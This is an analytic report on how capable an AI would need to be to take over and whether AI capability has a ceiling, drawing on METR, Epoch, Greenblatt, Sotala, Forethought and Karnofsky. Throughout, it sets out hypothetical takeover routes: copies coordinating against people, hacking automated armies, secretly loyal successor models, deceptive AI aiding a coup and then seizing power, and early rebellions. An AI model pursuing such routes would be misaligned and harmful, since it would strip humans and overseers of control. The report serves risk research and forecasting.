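# How capable an AI would have to be to take over, and whether AI capability has a ceiling

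## The two unknown levels and the scales used to measure AI

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over the world's major decisions and humans can no longer reverse it. This report considers how capable an AI that wanted such control would have to be to gain it against people who resist. Whether any AI would want it is a separate question with its own literature.

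Two unknown levels of capability bear on whether an AI could take over. The takeover level is the lowest capability at which an attempt would probably succeed, given stated resources, opponents and time. It differs with the circumstances, because an AI that runs as thousands of copies and faces unsuspecting governments needs less ability than one running on a single monitored server. The soft limit is a region of the capability scale where each further gain requires so many more resources, or brings so much less benefit, that progress levels off, even though no law of nature prevents it from continuing. If the soft limit is low enough, AI may never become able to take over.

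A third level on the same scale, top-expert level, is useful for comparison. An AI reaches it when it matches or beats the best human experts in virtually every task that a person can do remotely. People could recognise this level by using living experts as the standard. The takeover level and the soft limit have no such standard, because nobody has seen a capable AI attempt a takeover or seen AI progress flatten for good.

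A hard limit is a bound set by physics or mathematics that no design can pass. Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, lists several in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), the English version of a 2018 paper. For example, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the speed of light limits how quickly a mind spread over a large area can respond. He also describes an obstacle that would count as soft. On a materialist view of the mind, nothing in physics forbids a machine with human versatility, but it was unclear to him whether anyone could build one at a realistic cost. The distinction matters for forecasting because cheaper chips or a better algorithm may raise a soft limit. A hard limit is fixed, and becomes relevant only if AI can get near it before funding runs out.

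### The orderings that matter

Three points on a scale can be ordered in six ways, but a forecast depends mostly on where the soft limit falls relative to the takeover level.

If the soft limit is below the takeover level, AI never becomes capable enough to take over, however long developers keep trying, as long as the circumstances in the definition hold. But those circumstances can change. People can give AI systems control of factories, networks and weapons because doing so is profitable or militarily useful, and each such transfer lowers the takeover level without changing the soft limit. If the soft limit were only slightly below the takeover level, AI could therefore become dangerous without becoming more capable.

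If the limit on AI capability lies just above the level needed for a takeover, a takeover is possible, but well-prepared opponents might still defeat the AI. Progress would slow near that level, giving defenders years to study systems about as capable as the dangerous ones. Those years would also let slower developers catch up, so many separate systems would reach the takeover level, and any one of them could make the attempt.

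If the limit on AI capability is far above the takeover level, the technology itself would not slow or stop AI as it passes that level. The first system barely able to take over would soon be followed by others that could do so easily. The exact takeover level would therefore matter much less, since a moderate error in estimating it would change only when the danger arrives.

Whether top-expert level is above or below the takeover level affects how much warning people get. An AI might be able to take over while specialists still outperformed it at much ordinary remote work, and observers who judged it by its failures would underrate it. If the takeover level is higher, there would first be a period when AI does research, including AI research, as well as the best researchers. This would probably speed up progress toward the takeover level, unless the soft limit lay between the two levels.

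### Takahashi's four scenarios

Takahashi sorts the long-run possibilities by what stops AI from improving, and by whether it stops before or after AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination.

| Scenario | What happens to AI capability | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | A fundamental limit keeps AI that humans design, and its descendants, below human level | AI never operates autonomously without human instructions |
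| Ecosystem | Improvement meets a limit before any agent gains a decisive strategic advantage | Many AI agents depend on one another, and people cannot shut them down |
| Multipolar | Treaties or other outside factors halt improvement that the technology would allow | No agent dominates, but a shift in power could still produce one that does |
| Singleton | One agent keeps improving itself as if there were no limit | That agent gains a decisive strategic advantage |

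The upper-bound and ecosystem scenarios both contain a technical limit but lead to quite different futures. AI remains a tool in the upper-bound scenario, whereas in the ecosystem scenario it has learned to run the whole cycle of perceiving, judging and acting without instructions. Takahashi expects such systems to spread into virtually every part of society for economic reasons. People would come to rely on them as they now rely on the internet and the power grid, which nobody can switch off. If the agents or the links between them were complex enough, their collective behaviour would also be unpredictable. He allows for ecosystems of sub-human, human-level and superhuman agents, so the scenario covers a soft limit almost anywhere between basic autonomy and world domination.

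AI capability could therefore have a limit below decisive strategic advantage and still reach the takeover level. Takahashi sets a very demanding standard for a singleton, which must have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. He thinks this would take orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival has, because he expects the benefits of added computation to grow only logarithmically. A takeover, as defined here, does not require any single agent to meet that standard. A population of agents that humans depended on and could not shut down might come to control the world's major decisions together, without any one of them being dominant.

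He also makes a singleton less likely in his scheme by assuming at the outset that inventions spread at a constant rate and that imbalances of power even out after a time. He allows one exception, the "frozen accident", in which an agent gets a temporary lead by luck and makes it permanent before the others catch up. How much weight to give the singleton therefore depends a good deal on whether inventions do spread that steadily, which he does not try to establish in the paper.

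The upper-bound scenario has become less plausible since 2018, because AI agents now complete, unaided, software tasks that take skilled people many hours. This does not rule the scenario out, since Takahashi ties autonomy to coping with exceptional circumstances and changing environments, which well-defined software tasks test poorly. One can still argue that AI will hit a limit below top-expert level in some abilities, but it is much harder to defend a limit that keeps AI from acting on its own at all.

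### Task time horizon

None of these orderings includes a unit for measuring capability. The best-known candidate is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models and publishes its results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can run. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

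To obtain it, METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI then makes six independent attempts at each one. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its usual form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The current suite, which METR (2026) released in January under the name Time Horizon 1.1, contains more tasks than the original of 2025.

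METR's tasks are now nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could establish an upper bound. On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos Preview was still the newest model on the chart by late summer. This limit comes from the tasks, so it isn't evidence for or against a ceiling on AI capability.

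We also cannot use the trend to find the soft limit. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR has considered fitting a curve that levels off, but rejects it because the data showed no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve also looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the measurements give very different ceilings.

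There are good reasons to doubt that any particular time horizon, such as a month or a year, marks the takeover level. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real work. A program scores every answer, which excludes open-ended judgement. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalise mistakes. A takeover attempt would combine all the features that these tasks lack or rarely include, the most important being opponents. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no help in judging large risks. This seems too strong, because skill at long software and security tasks would be useful to an AI seeking control, but he is right that the tasks leave out most of what makes a takeover hard.

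Another problem is that a 50% success rate on each task is too low for a long plan. If a plan had ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success and no retries, it would work about once in a thousand attempts. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because many steps in a real plan would allow retries. But for the dangerous steps, the relevant horizon is one measured at a success rate well above 50%. METR does not report horizons at 99% because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Results vary a lot even within METR's task suite. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed on another third.

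### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses many benchmarks because any one of them stops distinguishing between AIs once they score near the top. A statistical model assigns each AI a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An AI's expected score on a benchmark is a logistic function of the slope times the difference between capability and difficulty. Because some AIs have taken both easier and harder benchmarks, the index can place an AI from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if no single benchmark is useful for testing both.

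Epoch sets the scale's units by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model at 165 is not ten per cent more capable than one at 150. Epoch describes a single value on its own as "an abstract number".

The newest score is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to a Globaia chart built on Epoch AI's data. The same chart puts GPT-4 at 122 for March 2023. Epoch had found the frontier advancing by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared. Models without that feature advanced by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's score, the frontier would have reached about 167 by November 2026, so the new score is six or seven points ahead, or about half a year. Some of that lead may be noise, because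 Epoch's 90% interval for a single model often spans three to five points, and Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch refits the index.

The ECI cannot show how capable an AI would have to be to take over. To place a benchmark on the scale, Epoch needs results from models that score well on it and models that score badly. Placing "take over the world" on the scale would require the same sort of data, which does not exist and which nobody would want to collect. Someone could guess that a takeover attempt would have a 50% chance of success at an ECI of 190 or of 400, and no existing score would count against either guess. A single index also hides the capability profile, meaning how strong a system is in each ability. A model that improves at mathematics can get a higher ECI without getting any better at deceiving an adversary.

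### Greenblatt's ladder

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measures capability by how much AI helps the people who build it. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times faster, compared with a baseline of having only the AI that was public in January 2023. The definition assumes that the company can spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries, and that staff have a reasonable time, such as six months, to adapt. The next level above these multiples is AI that dominates top human experts in virtually all remote work, while being at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. The highest level is very generally superhuman AI, which is far better than people at almost every cognitive task. Greenblatt acknowledges that this level is much less precise and that very little can be said about such systems.

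One of the three marks is thus already on the ladder. The ladder is also more practical than a test score, because the rung AI has reached directly affects how soon it will reach the next one. However, the ladder measures only labour, and AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so a company whose staff effectively worked five times faster would not make progress five times faster.

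Evidence on the lower rungs has become much better in the past year. Anthropic states that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output in every economic model he tries. That is a big assumption, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

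On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

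These figures measure progress, so converting them into a rung on the ladder requires an assumption about how much labour contributes. Suppose, for illustration, that progress grows with the square root of labour when computing power stays fixed. If AI is responsible for the whole doubling, it has multiplied labour by four, and if it is responsible for a factor of 1.5, by a little over two. That would put Anthropic's internal models somewhere around the 3x rung. Staff gave a much higher estimate. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that users of the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, in informal polls and interviews. Under the same assumption, progress would be 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's range. Either the staff overrate the help they get or labour matters less than the illustration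 supposes.

Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Both parties still place the models below top-expert level in AI research. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI uses broader categories. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, and Astra is the first model at that level that it has released externally (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

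The definition is hard to apply to AIs that generate or grade training data for reasoning models. Developers already use AIs this way, and it is unclear whether employees working at double speed could replace them. Counting such uses would make even fairly old models appear to speed up progress enormously, so Greenblatt counts only work that employees would otherwise do. But an AI that was mediocre at human tasks and superb at mass-producing training exercises could then set off very rapid progress while ranking low on the scale. Top-expert level requires an AI to beat every specialist, including engineers with years of experience at one particular factory, so an AI would reach it only long after surpassing people at most things that matter. Greenblatt has since relaxed this requirement to exclude such job-specific experience.

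The takeover level could be at any rung of the ladder, because the ladder measures usefulness in only one trade. An AI could multiply programmers' output many times without being able to win a conflict with a state. Another AI that was especially good at hacking or persuasion might be dangerous while still contributing only modestly to AI research.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All of this assumes that capability can be placed on a single scale, which some critics of the idea of superintelligence deny. They argue that intelligence is a collection of different abilities rather than a single quantity that a machine can have more or less of. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask whether AI is above or below the takeover level.

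Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that intelligence is not one number, that more computing hardware may not always produce more of it, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they argue that levels of intelligence can still be roughly ordered. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is a clear qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

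The reply refutes the claim that no ordering is possible. If one system is at least as good as another at everything relevant, and much better at most of it, we can rank them without combining their abilities into a score. Greenblatt's definition of top-expert level relies on this kind of comparison. But the chimpanzee example works because the gap is so wide. It doesn't help us rank two systems that are close in capability but have different strengths, such as one that writes better software and one that negotiates better. It also doesn't show that AI will open such a gap before it meets a soft limit. *If Anyone Builds It* claims only that complications and bottlenecks give no reason to expect AI to stop close to the human range.

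The single line is therefore a simplification, and it is more accurate for large differences than for small ones. For an AI with many separate abilities, the takeover level is a boundary around all the combinations of ability levels that would be enough to take over. Two models with the same index score might lie on opposite sides of that boundary.

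## What counts as takeover-level capability

If many combinations of abilities would be enough to take over, no test score can define the takeover level. A definition has to start from what an AI could achieve against people who resist. Writers on AI risk have proposed several such thresholds but disagree about which AIs are dangerous enough to count.

### Three thresholds

The most demanding threshold is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the standard of world domination that Takahashi uses to separate his scenarios. The advantage can include money, allies or a trusted position as well as technology, so an AI of moderate ability could meet this threshold if it started from a strong enough position.

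Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes a lower threshold called a major strategic advantage. An AI has this advantage when it could cause a catastrophe that seriously damages well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million people. Sotala wanted to cover cases such as an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without winning control. Such a disaster could also make a later takeover easier, because the surviving institutions would be worse at coordinating against the next AI that got out of control.

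An AI could meet either threshold without being superintelligent. It needs only what Sotala calls the crucial capabilities. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter his post summarises, he says these could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. Even human-level intelligence can be enough for a catastrophe, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

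The third threshold comes from *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post by Ben Weinstein-Raun on the forum LessWrong. He calls an AI agent "strategically superhuman" if it is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. This involves predicting what people and organisations will do, persuading them and building coalitions, and carrying out plans over years while circumstances change. He finds these skills mostly in leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen. An agent could have them and still be bad at many other things, because it could pay or persuade people to do those. He admits that the threshold is as vague as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but thinks it is closer to what makes an agent dangerous.

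In his view, humanity loses on the day someone creates such an agent, unless its goals are compatible with human interests or people can accurately model and limit what it can do. People might survive for some time afterwards, but they would no longer decide what happens.

### Two test cases

An AI that destroys civilisation and itself could meet one of these thresholds without meeting the others. Suppose it releases an engineered pathogen, then stops running because nobody is left to maintain the power stations. It had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one, because it never dominated the world. It is unclear whether it was strategically superhuman, because designing a pathogen requires none of the political skill on Weinstein-Raun's list. He claims that AI agents will not pose existential risks before they reach human level in strategy. An AI that was brilliant at biology and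 poor at politics would be a counterexample, and Sotala's account of crucial capabilities allows for such an AI.

This AI has not taken over in the sense used here either, because humans lose control of the world's major decisions but no AI gains it. A forecast of takeover therefore leaves out some of the worst things that AI could do, so a low probability of takeover does not imply a low probability of catastrophe.

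A commenter described to Weinstein-Raun a small agent running on a laptop without either of his two safeguards. The commenter argued that if the agent achieves little because it has few resources, humanity has surely not lost. Weinstein-Raun replied that his threshold concerns action, which depends on the situation, and that skill at strategic reasoning is not enough. Even a brilliant strategist on a laptop would meet the threshold only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups.

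The commenter was still unsure, because even the most capable groups are not very powerful without a lot of resources. He thought an AI with superhuman strategy and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage", which is far less than taking over the world. This objection seems right. The best-run company in the world cannot overthrow its own government, and outperforming every human group separately is easier than defeating all the groups that would unite against a takeover.

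| Threshold | AI that destroys civilisation and itself | Strategist on a laptop with no money |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Does not meet it | Does not meet it |
| Major strategic advantage | Meets it | Does not meet it |
| Strategically superhuman | Unclear | Does not meet it |
| Takeover level | Not shown to reach it | Below it on the laptop, perhaps above it elsewhere |

The three thresholds describe an AI together with its position in the world, while the last entry, the takeover level, is the capability an AI would need from a given position. If someone moved the strategist from the laptop to a data centre and gave it a budget, it would be no more capable, but it would need less capability to take over.

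Being confined to a laptop also limits an AI less if somebody listens to it. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it, and the AI in effect runs the company while still confined.

The takeover level depends on at least five circumstances: how many copies of the AI are running and how fast, what resources it starts with, what AI its opponents have, how far armies and industry already run without people, and how much time is available.

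### Copies and starting resources

Many copies of an AI can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If one copy has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in a computer system, 300 copies searching independently have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. This works only when failed attempts have little consequence. If 300 copies each tried to bribe a general, the authorities would find out long before the last attempt. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same things, so their attempts are not fully independent, and a problem that is too hard for the model may stay too hard however many copies work on it.

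Speed matters most when opponents have to respond at a human pace. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to seize a state, suggests that an advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. It could revise its plans many times before a cabinet could meet, but it would still have to wait for factories, deliveries and human accomplices.

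The fewer resources an AI starts with, the larger the advantage it has to create for itself. Readers of Bostrom's book debated this under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that with a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A 10,000-fold gain on $1 billion is $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time. By the same reasoning, a project that starts with $100 billion needs only a hundredth of the productivity gain.

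Another commenter thought the requirement too strong, arguing that an AI need not outproduce the whole economy if it can gain control of a well-chosen part of it, such as the armed forces of the largest countries, and that it could steal wealth that others produce. Christiano answered that theft helps an AI only if it is better at stealing than the rest of the world is. Because war requires large investments in personnel and equipment, he thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI firm's assets than the firm was to rob everyone else. But he allowed that a small project could gain enormously without theft if capacity for AI research suddenly became the world's most valuable resource. A company could then go from holding 0.01% of the world's wealth to holding 90%.

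The same readers disagreed about the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. One took this as a clear case of decisive strategic advantage. Others replied that the victories owed much to epidemics, that the Spaniards had captured the opposing leaders, and that many local people had fought on their side. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responded that an AI could have local help too, and that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. If he is right, an AI's starting resources include any existing divisions among its opponents. The conquests are still weak evidence about how capable an AI would have to be, because nobody knows how the Spaniards would have done against a united empire that was immune to their diseases.

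People may also simply give an AI resources. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala expects AI to make up a growing share of the economy, which would strengthen the incentive to give it control. An AI already running a large corporation would need to acquire much less by theft or persuasion.

### The lead over the defenders' AI

The people defending against a takeover will have their own AI, which will also improve. It may therefore be impossible to define takeover-level capability as a fixed level.

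Suppose that a takeover succeeds only if the attacking AI is at least 25 points ahead of the defenders' best AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 25 points are invented for the illustration. The attacker is the newest model inside some company, and the best model that the defenders trust is six months older. The lead is then the speed of progress multiplied by the delay:

lead = speed × delay

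At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, a six-month delay gives the attacker a 7-point lead. If nothing else changes, the lead stays at 7 points whether the attacker scores 170 or 400. No takeover follows at any score, because the defenders have improved by just as much.

The attacker could get the lead it needs if progress became four times as fast and the delay stayed the same, or if progress continued at its current rate and the defenders needed two years to check each model before relying on it. Either change would produce a lead of 28 points. If progress instead flattened at a soft limit, the defenders would catch up within six months.

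Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use similar reasoning about rival states in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that there may be no level of AI that gives a state a decisive strategic advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including AI just one level lower, though those who want their country to win the race seem to expect one. A state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29.

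They also give reasons why a leader might not get far enough ahead. Because of diminishing returns to computing power and data, catching up would take fewer resources than advancing the frontier. Rivals can train their own models on the leading model's outputs, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would keep out the best-resourced states. A rival that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. They consider none of these reasons conclusive.

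The argument only partly carries over to an AI that acts against humans. A state that steals a rival's model can use it against that rival, but if people try to defend themselves with a copy of the attacking AI, the copy may share the attacker's goals. Sabotage carries over better, because people can cut the power to a data centre, at least until the AI is also running somewhere else.

A bigger difference is how they treat an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly builds a better one. They accept that this could create a large gap in capability, but doubt that it would give a state a decisive advantage, because such fast progress would make the state more likely to lose control of its own AI. That is a reason for a government not to race, but it is no reassurance about AI takeover, which might begin when people lose control of the leading AI.

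The illustration also assumes that the required lead is the same at every level of capability, and that the defenders' AI stays on their side. That lead might shrink if more capable AI led to weapons that an equally capable defender could not stop. If the models guarding against a takeover joined it, the attacker would need no lead.

A commenter on Weinstein-Raun's post raised the same issue by asking whether his standard, the best human groups, includes groups that have powerful AI to help them. If it does, the threshold rises as AI improves, and perhaps no agent would ever cross it, however powerful AI became. If it doesn't, an agent could cross the threshold and still be weaker than people with AI assistance, so crossing it would not mean that humanity had lost.

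Weinstein-Raun did not mind if the threshold moved, since what groups of people can do changes anyway. Crowdfunding, for example, made new kinds of coordination possible. The commenter then suggested that keeping the threshold ahead of AI might be the most obvious way out of the danger. Weinstein-Raun agreed that this was possible in principle, but it was not his main hope, because AI systems could copy most of the improvements that humans made to their own abilities. He called this "strategy-stealing". The exceptions he gave were improvements to people themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces.

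His reply shows why AI assistance may not give humans a growing advantage, but not that humans would fall behind. Copying a strategy doesn't provide the money, factories and legal authority needed to carry it out, and humans start with nearly all of these. If both sides used equally good strategies, the AI would probably keep roughly the share of power it began with. It could take over only if it had something humans could not copy, or if humans handed over their resources.

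Nobody has worked out how large a lead would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), lists about 400 open research questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks from AI. Two of them are how a US government project might use advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and how to measure the American lead. Both questions are about states, but a full answer to the first would have to include how capable the AI must be. Barnett and Scher also think some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. A defender with equally good AI might therefore prevent a takeover but still suffer a catastrophe.

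### Automated armies and industry

Today an AI that wanted to use an army would have to persuade, deceive or coerce the people in it. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that power is spread through society because these people can refuse to cooperate. Replacing them with machines removes the need for their cooperation. Its report is mainly about human leaders using obedient AI to stage a coup, but the same change would help an AI acting for itself.

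If robots and autonomous weapons did most of the fighting, an AI could take control of an army by hacking its software. It might not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening. The AI would need much less political skill and would mainly need to be good at hacking.

An AI could also gain control before the weapons were deployed. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces staff with AI and orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, until a system loyal to him reaches the armed forces. An AI with goals of its own could do this without an executive's order if people trusted it to build its successors. Forethought also notes that deceptively misaligned AI might help a human coup succeed and later seize power itself.

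Automated industry affects whether an AI's control would last. An AI that depends on people to run power stations and chip factories has to keep them cooperating, and they can strike. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might fail once AI can do the strikers' work. Automation also changes the first test case, in which an AI destroys civilisation and perishes with it. If machines could maintain the power stations, the AI would survive and the same attack could end in a takeover.

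The report concerns AI that surpasses top experts in areas such as weapons development and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges that both were well beyond the technology of April 2025. Partial automation would lower the capability needed for takeover by less than full automation would, and some forms might raise it, since automated defences can react faster than human ones. The capability needed would also depend on how governments buy the systems. Forethought recommends that they use several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If they did, an AI would have to compromise several different systems at about the same time.

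### The time available

An AI with ten years to prepare can take over with less capability than one with a month. It can build up money and allies slowly, and wait while people automate more of the economy. What Sotala calls the gradual takeover requires no attack. People come to depend on AI systems, as in Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, and in Sotala's version the systems end up making all the decisions.

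Waiting is risky for an AI if others might act first. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage with enough time to prepare. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is still small. An AI might also make a more limited move, such as securing enough independence to resist a stronger rival.

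The first attempts could therefore come from AIs well below the takeover level. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak AIs rebel because each expects that if it waits, a more capable one will win. People contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage. This would warn people before any AI was likely to succeed, though the damage could leave them less able to stop the next attempt.

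## The argument that roughly human-level AI would be enough

Weak AIs that rebel early might do great damage and still lose. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs with about the abilities of skilled people could win. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, he considers systems that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can do remotely from a computer. That puts them at top-expert level or a little below it. Earlier accounts of takeover, including Bostrom's, gave the AI "cognitive superpowers", such as inventing overwhelming weapons or manipulating anyone it talked to. Karnofsky thinks that a large enough population of AIs could manage without them. His argument has four premises:

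- Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can at once run an enormous number of copies.
- The copies coordinate with one another against people.
- They acquire money, human allies and hardware that people cannot switch off.
- A population that has human skills, and that rivals humanity in numbers and resources, can defeat it.

If all four are true, the takeover level is no higher than human level.

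### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Karnofsky takes his costs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power a transformative AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the AI could also provide

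10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million copy-years,

where a copy-year is one copy running for one year. Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. It is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. He expects it to be only the start, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more copies per chip.

Both inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates. The computation needed to run the AI is a tenth of her figure, and using hers reduces the number of copies to 32 million. The training computation is ten times what she expected to be available in 2036, the year of Karnofsky's example. With her figures for both, the number is 3 million. Karnofsky says that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, since they imply a later AI that needed much more computation to train. This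 is correct, but it also means that his argument is weakest if human-level AI arrives early and takes little computation to train, because its developer would then have little hardware for running copies.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* checked Karnofsky's premise another way. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Generating a token takes about as much computation as training on one, to within a factor of ten. A developer that uses its training budget again to run the model therefore gets roughly as much text as the model learned from, which could be much of the internet. The commenter came to accept the premise but expected the number of copies per training budget to level off once developers ran short of data. Reinforcement learning may postpone that, because the model produces its own training material.

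### The count with newer figures

Nobody knows how much computation a human-level AI will need, but we can repeat the calculation with estimates for existing models. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that running GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

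We also need to know how many tokens equal an hour of human work. One Epoch estimate is 30,000, based on people thinking at about 380 words a minute. Its other estimate is between 100,000 and a million, which is how many tokens GPT-5 typically used on METR's tasks to do what takes a person an hour.

| Inputs | FLOP to train | FLOP per second for one copy | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
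| Grok 4's training, GPT-5 at human thinking speed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 to 5 × 10¹² | 3 to 19 million |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5 at its rate on METR's tasks | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 95,000 to 6 million |

The answer is therefore between 17 and about 3,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's. Nearly all of the drop comes from the smaller training run, because his figure for the computation needed to run the AI is close to the top of the new range. Newer models may have taken more computation to train. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. That would multiply the counts by 2.6 if running a model took the same amount of computation, though larger models usually take more.

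A single training run is also no longer a good measure of the hardware a developer has. Epoch AI starts from the chips OpenAI used to serve its customers, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that, at tasks GPT-5 can do, these chips could do the daily work of 7 million people on eight-hour days, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gives only about 100,000. That brain estimate is also Cotra's central figure for the computing power needed to run one copy, so the definition of a "copy" affects the answer more than any recent purchase of chips.

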